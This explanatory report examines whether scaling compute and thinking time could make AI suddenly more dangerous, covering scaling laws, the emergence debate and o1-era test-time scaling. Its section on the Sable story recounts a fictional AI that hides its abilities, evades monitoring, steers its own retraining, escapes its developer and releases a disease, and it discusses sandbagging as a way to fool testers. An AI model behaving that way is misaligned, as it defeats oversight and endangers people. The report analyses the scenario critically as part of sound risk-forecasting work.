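# Does scaling compute and thinking time make AI systems qualitatively more dangerous?

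## What compute, thinking time and a jump in danger mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and other output. They learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, while they process very large amounts of text. Much of their progress has come from more computation, first in training and, since 2024, also while the finished model works on a problem. Some writers argue that this growth could produce a sudden jump in dangerous ability. They think one very large training run, or one trained model left to think for long enough, could yield a system able to do serious harm that its predecessors could not do, and that earlier measurements would give no warning. Others expect steady gains that testers can measure in advance. The two views call for different precautions, because testing at intervals lets developers and governments prepare for a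 steady rise in danger but not for a jump that happens between tests.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple way to estimate it. A model reads text as tokens, which are word pieces. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error, and which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes about 6N operations per token. For D tokens of training text:

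training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI's GPT-3 model, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts its training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula then implies roughly 300 billion training tokens.

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions on text the model has not seen. If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

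Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that this loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, with some of their trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curve is a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent, about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. A more general version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, adds a floor:

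L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The same work presents the law as a local description of a range of experiments, not a universal theorem.

There are good reasons for that warning. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should put most additional compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that much also depends on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they found no law in their small models, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. The smooth curve describes well-tuned models, and a badly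 tuned run can depart from it.

The loss curve shows no jump, but it measures how well a model predicts text, while people fear what the model can do. The link between the two is only partly understood. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities when trained on the same data, but they add that those abilities can be hard to know in advance. A developer may therefore forecast the next model's loss closely without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

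### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training that follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but 6 × N × D does not capture it well because generating the attempts also uses compute. Pretraining loss does not measure the result either, so a model can gain a great deal of ability in this stage without moving along the curve that Kaplan and colleagues described.

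Inference compute, also called test-time compute or thinking time, is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. It involves only the forward pass, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues left that term out because it is small for short texts, but it becomes substantial for very long ones. For a model the size of GPT-3, an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training the model took as much computation as about 900 million such answers. A user can therefore multiply a model's thinking time by a thousand and still use a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Ability gained from longer thinking needs no new training run, and a law that counts only training compute does not account for it.

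A model can use more inference compute by making one longer attempt, called serial scaling, or many separate attempts, called parallel scaling. Testers usually cap an attempt with a token budget, the most text the model may read and write. A capability curve plots the success rate against the inference compute allowed. The results also depend on the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps it working in a loop until a task is complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

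### Three senses of a jump

"Qualitatively more dangerous" can mean at least three things, and a piece of evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A *threshold jump* occurs when AI systems go from almost never succeeding at a task to succeeding reliably. It is measured by the success rate on a particular task, such as solving a certain kind of mathematical problem or gaining control of a test network.

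A *trend break* occurs when progress departs from its earlier path. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for one by fitting several curves to past results on four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. It reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability estimated from many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also reports that growth in the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability.

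A *change in behaviour* occurs when a system starts to act in a way that earlier systems did not, such as deceiving its operators or exceeding the limits of its task. Tests of ability alone will not reveal this change, because they do not measure how the system uses its abilities.

Steady progress produces threshold jumps all the time, because every task becomes feasible at some level of ability. Ability can also start to rise faster than its past trend while every seriously harmful task stays out of reach. A new system can behave differently from the last one without being more able, or behave the same way despite being far more able.

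### Ability and danger

An AI system's ability to do harm is only one condition for harm. The system must also be inclined to use that ability, or someone with bad intentions must have access to the system and know how to direct it. The developer's safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on who may use the model, must fail, and so must outside defences such as up-to-date software or controls on biological materials.

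All of these can change while a model's ability stays the same. A developer who publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download immediately gives up most control over who can use it. When a software company fixes a flaw, every model that could have exploited it becomes slightly less dangerous. Danger can therefore rise sharply without a jump in ability, and may barely change after one.

Developers' safety frameworks reflect this distinction. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable "in the absence of sufficient safeguards", such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report also describes a test that comes closer to measuring harm than a benchmark does. Novices carry out a simulation of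 the core steps, some with access to a model and some without, and the difference in their success is the model's uplift. Even a large uplift doesn't show whether anyone would attempt a real attack or whether real defences would stop them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about threshold jumps since 2022 under the name of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some authors use the word for sudden gains in accuracy with scale, which are the subject of this dispute, and others use it for any ability that developers did not explicitly train.

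Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They collected dozens of examples in which accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

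The most instructive example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and roughly eight times the compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), so more scale fixed a failure that experts had thought might require a different design. However, Wei and colleagues did not treat the compute threshold as fixed for a given task, since better data or training methods can make an ability possible with less compute.

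*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) traces the safety concern to Ganguli and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If the loss per token falls smoothly with scale, the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly. But if the test requires L correct tokens in a row and gives no partial credit, the score is about p^L, which stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply, even though the model has been improving all along.

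The researchers tested this in several ways. When they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect result, the jump became a steady improvement. Adding test questions revealed that the smaller models had been getting some answers right all along, but too rarely to show up in a short test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option. The LaMDA models' jumps disappeared when the researchers used a score that reflects how much probability the model gave the correct option. They also deliberately created "emergent" abilities in small image models by adding a cut-off to the scoring.

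Another weakness in the original evidence is the wide spacing between model sizes. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and almost any improvement across such a gap will look abrupt.

In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer offered the reassuring conclusion that larger models perform better, but nothing shows that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. The paper is more cautious. In its limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They had found that loss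 on six emergent tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they considered scoring an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification tasks that involve no long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of multiple-choice scoring answers much of that objection, but it does not show when performance on a given task will cross its threshold.

### A task of 32 steps

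Another reply to the mirage argument matters more for danger. Researchers can give partial credit when they mark a test, but outside the test, completing part of a task often achieves nothing. Someone who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a computer network has not taken it over. When harm is all-or-nothing, an all-or-nothing score is the right one, and a jump in that score reflects a real jump in consequences even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

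If a model succeeds at each step of a task with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the whole task, then it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from this formula the length of task that a system completes half the time, about ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success at each step | Success over 32 steps | Task length at 50% success |
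|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

An improvement in the success rate on a single step from 90% to 99% would attract little attention on a benchmark, but over 32 steps it takes a system from nearly always failing to succeeding most of the time. The table also shows how easily testers can miss the early part of the curve. A model with a 3% chance of completing the task has about a 70% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, which a report would record as a score of zero.

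The same numbers weaken the idea that a threshold jump comes without warning. A tester who knows the steps in a task and measures each one can see the improvement and estimate when a system will be able to complete the whole task. The jump may still surprise testers who don't know the steps or don't measure them.

Real models can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models the full plan for a very simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Nearly all were close to perfect on the first step. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in that experiment, fell below 50% within 15 turns because its accuracy per step declined as the task went on. This was partly due to the length of the text and partly because models made more errors when the text contained their own earlier errors. Larger models were no better in this second respect. Forecasts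 that use first-step accuracy as p in p^t will therefore be too optimistic.

Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes in this way, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025, completed over 2,100. On this narrow task, the switch to thinking produced a clear threshold jump. Sinha and colleagues also tried to reproduce the benefit of a larger model by combining many parallel answers from a smaller one, but this did not work.

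Training, as well as thinking time, affects how long a task a model can complete. *h1* (2025) describes experiments that chained school mathematics problems together, so that each problem was one step of a longer task. Better accuracy on single problems did not necessarily carry over to long chains. Reinforcement learning on chains of up to three problems, however, raised success on longer chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%. A model's step accuracy before such training may therefore be a poor basis for forecasting how long a task it can complete afterwards.

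### Whether forecasters can see sudden gains coming

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved the argument from scoring to other questions, including how often performance on particular tasks improves predictably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related task scores to pretraining loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included some sudden jumps, but also tasks on which larger models did worse, tasks with no trend, and tasks whose results were too noisy to fit. The experimental set-up also made a difference. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell with scale in one research group's data but followed a clean trend in another's.

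Better methods can recover some of this predictability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network, instead of using a fixed formula, to forecast accuracy from a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. However, an average can hide a large error on a single task. The method also extrapolates from scores already observed, so it helps least with an ability that has not yet begun to appear.

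Other work suggests that some jumps are real and partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times each on the same addition task, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. They then tested the models on adding numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not, with few in between. The division remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the mirage argument does not explain it. The proportion of models that succeeded changed smoothly with size.

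Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in larger models. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the retrained copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently performed at or above chance. This jump is modest, because much of the difference between the two groups was whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format.

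Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They studied five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten random seeds at each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump varied between seeds, and it came earlier, on average, in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The jump coincided with the model acquiring a useful pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied that pattern into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of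 the missing ability appeared at once.

These results count against both of the original positions. Some abilities arrive abruptly in an individual model, however they are scored. But there need not be a critical size at which they arrive, and the odds of a model having an ability can rise gradually with size. A few smaller models will then show the ability before most models have it, which in principle gives a warning. In practice, a developer trains only one or a few models at the largest scale and cannot observe the odds directly. Copying a sequence in a model of 410 million parameters is also very different from a dangerous ability in a leading system, and none of these experiments tested the latter.

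### The choice of axis

Even with perfect data, whether a curve jumps depends partly on which measure someone plots. The table of the 32-step task supports three correct graphs of the same three models. Accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95% to 99%, so improvement seems to be slowing down, with gains of five points and then four. Success on the whole task rises by 16 points and then 53. The length of task the models complete half the time grows from 7 steps to 14 to 69.

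Sinha and colleagues apply this point to METR's time horizon, which had been doubling about every seven months. In their simple model, each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last. For the length of task a system completes half the time to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, its accuracy on each step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%.

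The horizontal axis can also make gradual progress look sudden. Researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance represents a tenfold increase. An apparent jump on such a graph may have taken ten times the compute, and a developer who increased compute in smaller steps would have seen the stages in between.

General ability has no natural unit of measurement. A success rate on a fixed task runs from 0 to 100% and means the same thing at every point, but an ECI score comes from a statistical model that assumes a particular relationship between ability and benchmark scores. A different assumption could stretch one part of the scale and compress another while keeping the AI models in almost the same order. A change in the mix of benchmarks could also bend the trend line. Epoch AI's finding that the ECI rose 90% faster after April 2024 therefore depends on treating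 a point at the top of the scale as equal to a point lower down. Support from other measures strengthens the finding, but it still describes scores. A threshold jump on a specified task is easier to establish, because it only requires showing that systems that used to fail at the task now succeed.

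## The Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. In the middle chapters, they make the case for a sudden jump through the story of Sable, a fictional AI that becomes dangerous in a single night. The story shows what would have to be true for one long run to produce such a change, though it is not evidence about real systems.

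### One night at Galvanic

In the book, a fictional company called Galvanic has just trained an AI model called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with the channel's video version, quotes the passages that describe the model. Sable has long-term memory, so it can learn and remember what it has learned. It talks in English but does most of its reasoning in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers. It also performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. The training method is new, and nobody knows what abilities it will produce.

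Galvanic runs Sable on a large set of math problems overnight for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Sable solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that nobody had proved when the book came out, but it holds back because a proof would attract too much attention.

By then Sable has other aims. During the night its thinking shifts into concepts that Galvanic's monitoring fails to recognise, and it works out how to influence its next round of training so that later versions share its goals. In the following months copies of Sable escape the company's control, gather money and computers, and release a disease that makes humanity depend on AI for treatments. Humanity dies out after Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

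Yudkowsky and Soares depict Galvanic as a fairly careful company so that readers would not blame the disaster on negligence, as they explain on the book's website in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* They expect the most reckless real companies to take fewer precautions than Galvanic does.

### A trillion vectors and 14,000 years

The book gives enough numbers to check the size of the run. Each GPU produces 100 vectors per second, and sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds:

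100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

Yudkowsky and Soares say a human would need 14,000 years to think as much as Sable does. They assume that one vector is worth one English word and that a person thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day. At that rate, a person thinks 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year, and needs about 14,300 years for a trillion words. The book's figure is therefore right for the rounded total but slightly low for the exact total of 1.15 trillion, which would take about 16,400 years.

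Whether a vector is worth a word is much less certain. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 16,384 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 262,000 bits, so a model that passes vectors to itself might think more efficiently than one that has to write its thoughts in words. But that capacity is only an upper limit, and much of a vector may be redundant or contribute nothing to solving the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention only the possibility that a vector is worth more than a word.

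The comparison also treats parallel thinking as one long train of thought. Each GPU in the story thinks 30 times as fast as the imagined human, so in one night it does about a month of human thinking. Sable's run therefore amounts to 200,000 separate months of thinking rather than one mind working for 16,400 years. Two hundred thousand people with a month each cannot make a discovery that depends on a long series of earlier discoveries unless they pass results to one another very quickly.

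Amdahl's law, a standard formula for parallel computing, shows how steps that must wait for earlier ones limit the speedup from extra GPUs. If such steps make up 1% of the work, the speedup is at most a factor of 100, and the night yields about 8 years of human thinking. If they make up 0.1%, the night yields about 80 years. To get anywhere near 14,000 years, almost all of the work would have to run in parallel.

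Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that Sable is "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than like 200,000 people talking. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the parallel scaling law. Without it, the same hardware would run a very large number of separate month-long attempts.

Even so, the run uses far more computation than ordinary chatbot use. If Sable had a trillion parameters, the run would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of two operations per parameter per token. That is close to what Google used to train PaLM.

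### The premises behind the story

The story presents a chain of events, but the argument behind it has four premises:

| Premise | Does it concern compute? |
|---|---|
| Ability keeps rising as thinking grows to enormous amounts | Yes |
| Large runs reach plans that small runs do not | Yes |
| Nobody tests the system at that scale first | Partly, because it also depends on what the company chooses to do |
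| The system's aims differ from its makers' | No |

If all four hold, a company can start a run with a system that looks safe and finish with one that is able and inclined to carry out a harmful plan. In the terms of the previous section, Sable goes through a threshold jump and a change in behaviour on the same night. People die only if safeguards and outside defences also fail.

Under the p^t formula, gradual gains in accuracy per step can produce a jump in success on a long plan, which makes the premise about plans easier to accept. However, the formula assumes that accuracy per step keeps improving with more thinking, so it is not evidence for the premise that ability keeps rising.

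Most of the book's argument is about the premise about aims, which would be just as worrying in a system that improved slowly. Someone can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers cannot reliably control an AI's aims and still doubt that a night of thinking could turn a harmless system into a catastrophic one. It is also possible to reject their view of aims but worry about a large run because a person with bad intentions could direct it.

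### Would the company have seen it coming?

In his *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk from AI seriously and worked with the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called the parallel scaling law a "deus ex machina". He did not find it especially implausible, but thought it moved the story away from the future that more moderate forecasters expect, in which many competing AIs improve over years, and towards one in which a single AI suddenly turns from safe to dangerous. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a discovery is likely, they should have defended that view at length, because it is their main disagreement with everyone else. If they don't think it is likely, he saw no reason to include it except to favour their own side.

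AI in Context's version of the story drops both the parallel scaling law and the reasoning in vectors. Its Sable reasons in tokens and runs as many separate copies, like a more capable version of current models. AI in Context concludes that a risky situation might not require any major change in design. This version is more realistic, but it removes the mechanism that made the sixteen hours of reasoning so significant. Separate copies can try many approaches at once, but nothing in the set-up explains why their work would add up to thousands of years of connected thought.

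A more practical objection is that Galvanic would have measured the scaling law on smaller runs. The full run takes 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $6 million to $13 million at an assumed $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. A trial on 20,000 GPUs would cost a tenth of that, so a company about to use 200,000 GPUs on an untried method would have good commercial reasons to run the trial first.

The trial's results would depend on how ability grows with the number of GPUs. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful plan has 32 steps and that every tenfold increase in GPUs halves the error rate per step, from 20% on 200 GPUs to 2.5% on 200,000. The system's chance of completing the plan is then less than 0.1% on 200 GPUs, 3% on 2,000, 19% on 20,000 and 44% on 200,000. A trial at a thousandth of full scale would show nothing alarming, but anyone who ran the right tests at a tenth of full scale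 would get a clear warning.

Defenders of the story have two replies. The first is that developers who find a promising method tend to scale it up in large steps, at least doubling the compute and often more, and competition may lead them to skip the stages in between. A large step could then add more ability than the company's safeguards can handle. The second is that Sable hides what it can do, so Galvanic's measurements would have been too low in any case. But this second reply works only if deception begins early. In a smaller run, Sable would have to be capable enough to see a reason for hiding its ability and to do so undetected, before it was capable of anything much worse. That could happen, but it is an additional assumption about behaviour that does not follow from the scaling law.

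Critics also expect a method that works a little to come before one that works well. Researchers usually have to adjust many settings before a new technique works well, and a company would probably scale up a mediocre version as soon as it was worth the money. People would then have seen weaker systems similar to Sable, with some of the same abilities and perhaps some of the same faults.

In the LessWrong discussion that followed Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a defender answered with the example of the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He said it combined extensive training in tool use, reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and large amounts of AI-generated data. His best guess was that these advances first came together successfully in one big training run. This is a guess about a company's private work, and his comparison groups several model releases into one generation.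 The example shows that several large improvements can reach the public at nearly the same time, but not that the result surprised the developer, which the Sable story requires.

### One Sable or many

No other AI of similar strength plays a part in the story, although in reality several companies usually release comparable models within months of one another. Rival systems nearly as capable as Sable might notice its activities, compete with it for resources or help people defend themselves.

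Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their conclusion depends on there being only one AI. In a passage that Harms quotes, they say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the right moment to act together. In their online material, they say it is hard to predict whether one system will dominate. Rival systems would offer little protection if their aims were also wrong and they found it useful to cooperate. But if there were thousands of comparable AIs, no single overnight run would create the danger, so limiting the compute used in any one run would do less to prevent it.

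In the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects developers to get huge amounts of work from less capable AIs before anyone builds a superintelligence. If those earlier systems were trustworthy, they could help make their successors safe. He gave an example of enough help to change the situation: a million AIs, somewhat smarter than humans, each working on the problem for the equivalent of 100 years.

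Another commenter, habryka, thought it very unlikely that developers could get so much safety work from AIs without slowing down or pausing. Greenblatt replied that his best guess of the amount needed to remove most of the risk was about 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, a fiftieth of the original figure. This seemed far less implausible to habryka, though he still disagreed. Both accepted that useful but weaker systems would come first. They disagreed about whether there would be enough time to use them, which depends more on how fast developers move than on whether ability rises suddenly.

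### How much discontinuity the story needs

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the book relies on a fast takeoff but gives no reasons to expect one. In a fast takeoff, AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks. Collier pointed out that recent progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. If that continues, she wrote, people will have more than one chance to get safety right, because they can learn from systems that cannot yet do catastrophic damage.

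Collier's appeal to scaling laws is only partly convincing. Pretraining loss has been predictable, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on most individual tasks have not. She is more convincing when she says that the world has already spent years with AIs between the level of an ordinary person and a great scientist, a range Yudkowsky once predicted AI would pass through in almost no time.

Harms, who works at MIRI, replied that the book depends on neither the new scaling law nor an intelligence explosion, by which he means AI systems improving themselves faster and faster. Sable goes through one only after it controls the planet, and Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares plotted it this way on purpose. He also argued that progress can be both continuous and very fast, since *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

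Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft, but they have only one chance to deflect the asteroid, and failure is permanent. Similarly, experience with weaker AIs is useful, but it doesn't give anyone practice with a system that could take over the world. He added that an AI too weak to seize power has little reason to plan for it, so the first dangerous system might also be the first to scheme seriously, though he considered this uncertain.

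In her reply on LessWrong, Collier then conceded that she had described the takeoff in terms that were too extreme. But she maintained that the story makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AI to match humans in general ability and the systems before it. Sable in effect gains a new ability and desire to escape overnight, and no earlier AI in the book could deliberately change itself during training to reason better.

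Her critics said she had misread several details. The book states that AI models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024, so the new development is Sable's ability to act on such thoughts successfully. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in vectors. The main critic accepted that Sable's control over its own training was a new ability. He expected reality to be somewhat more continuous than the story, though he did not think the difference was large.

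These corrections make the story less discontinuous, but they also strengthen Collier's best question. If Sable is a more capable version of systems that already misbehave, why wouldn't studying those systems help to contain it? The book's answer is that companies restrain AIs with shallow tricks, which fail once the AI's abilities are deep enough. Collier objected that calling the tricks shallow and the abilities deep just assumes that the tricks will fail. Whether a safeguard holds depends on the safeguard and the system, and both can be tested. Her objection to the story's argument is sound, but it doesn't show that real safeguards will hold.

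She also questioned how easily intelligence turns into power. Biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that an AI could develop diseases and treatments as Sable does without many laboratory experiments, which take time however fast the AI thinks. If they are right, more thinking time would produce plans much sooner than results.

Another participant went further and rejected the idea of a decisive moment. He expected successive AI systems to take over more and more of the economy and government, with people correcting faults in each generation as they appeared. Others replied that this could still end badly, because society might lose the ability to change course long before anyone noticed. Such a gradual loss of control would be a very different danger from the one at Galvanic.

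In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They say Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible and had a superintelligence almost at once. They cite the atomic bomb and the arrival of ChatGPT as examples of sudden leaps. Both surprised the public, but people inside the projects had seen the intermediate results, so the examples are better evidence that a leap can surprise the public than that it can surprise its developers.

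### What each side should expect to observe

Although nobody can rerun the story, its premises about scale lead to different expectations from those of its critics:

| Observation | If the Sable story is broadly right | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Very large runs | Results far exceed what smaller runs predicted | Smaller runs predict the results reasonably well |
| Parallel thinking | Many linked copies achieve nearly as much as one equally long train of thought | Extra copies add less and less on problems with many dependent steps |
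| New methods | The first version used at large scale already brings a huge gain | Weaker versions appear first |
| Competing developers | One system can pull far ahead before rivals respond | Several systems stay close in ability |
| Safeguards | Measures that worked in short runs fail abruptly in long ones | Failures become more common by degrees, and tests detect them |

Some of the evidence already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how AI models' capabilities change with larger token budgets, and developers have let them work for days on famous open problems in mathematics.

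Other observations would not settle the dispute. Harms and Collier both expect warning signs before a catastrophe, so examples of misbehaviour in current models fit either view. Smooth progress would count against an overnight jump, but it would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's wider claim, since they believe a slow path to superintelligence also ends in disaster. Hidden ability is the hardest case to judge, because if a model deliberately held back, as Sable does with the Riemann hypothesis, its test results would level off and testers could wrongly conclude that it had reached its limit.

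## o1 and o3: what longer thinking buys and what it costs

In the Sable story, a model becomes dangerous because it thinks for a very long time. Real models began to gain a great deal from extra thinking in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. That December, its successor, o3, gave the best-known demonstration of a very large thinking budget. Both results are old by the field's standards, but they still show how performance rises with thinking time, a trend that a system like Sable would have to break, and how much each further gain costs.

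### How a model learns to use its time

Developers turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model by using reinforcement learning on a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. They don't have to show the model how to reason, because it is right more often when it checks a result or abandons a dead end, and training strengthens those habits. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one fails.

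A longer chain of reasoning helps partly because each extra token adds computation and the model can use the text to keep track of intermediate results. Backtracking also makes long tasks more likely to succeed. On the 32-step task described earlier, 95% accuracy per step gave only a 19% chance of success. If the model catches and repairs four out of five of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 72%.

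Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, found that reinforcement learning made answers somewhat better even at the same length, but that most of the gain came from the model's new ability to use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long well. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they started from. Running them at full length cost about 30 times as much, and users pay that cost for every answer.

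### A hundred attempts at one answer

Users can also use thinking time to have a model attempt the same problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this repeated sampling from extending a single chain of reasoning, and from a search in which a program scores unfinished chains and continues the most promising ones.

Repeated sampling is the easiest of these methods to analyse. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore:

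pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

But pass@k counts a success when any of the k attempts is right. In this example, the attempts include, on average, one right answer and 99 wrong ones, so a user who picks at random still has only a 1% chance of getting the right one. Majority voting does not help much either, because a wrong answer that appears three times will usually beat a right answer that appears once. A checker can help a great deal, but its errors limit how much. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about five wrong answers pass for each right one. A user who picks at random from the accepted answers will be right about 17% of the time, and further attempts will not improve those odds.

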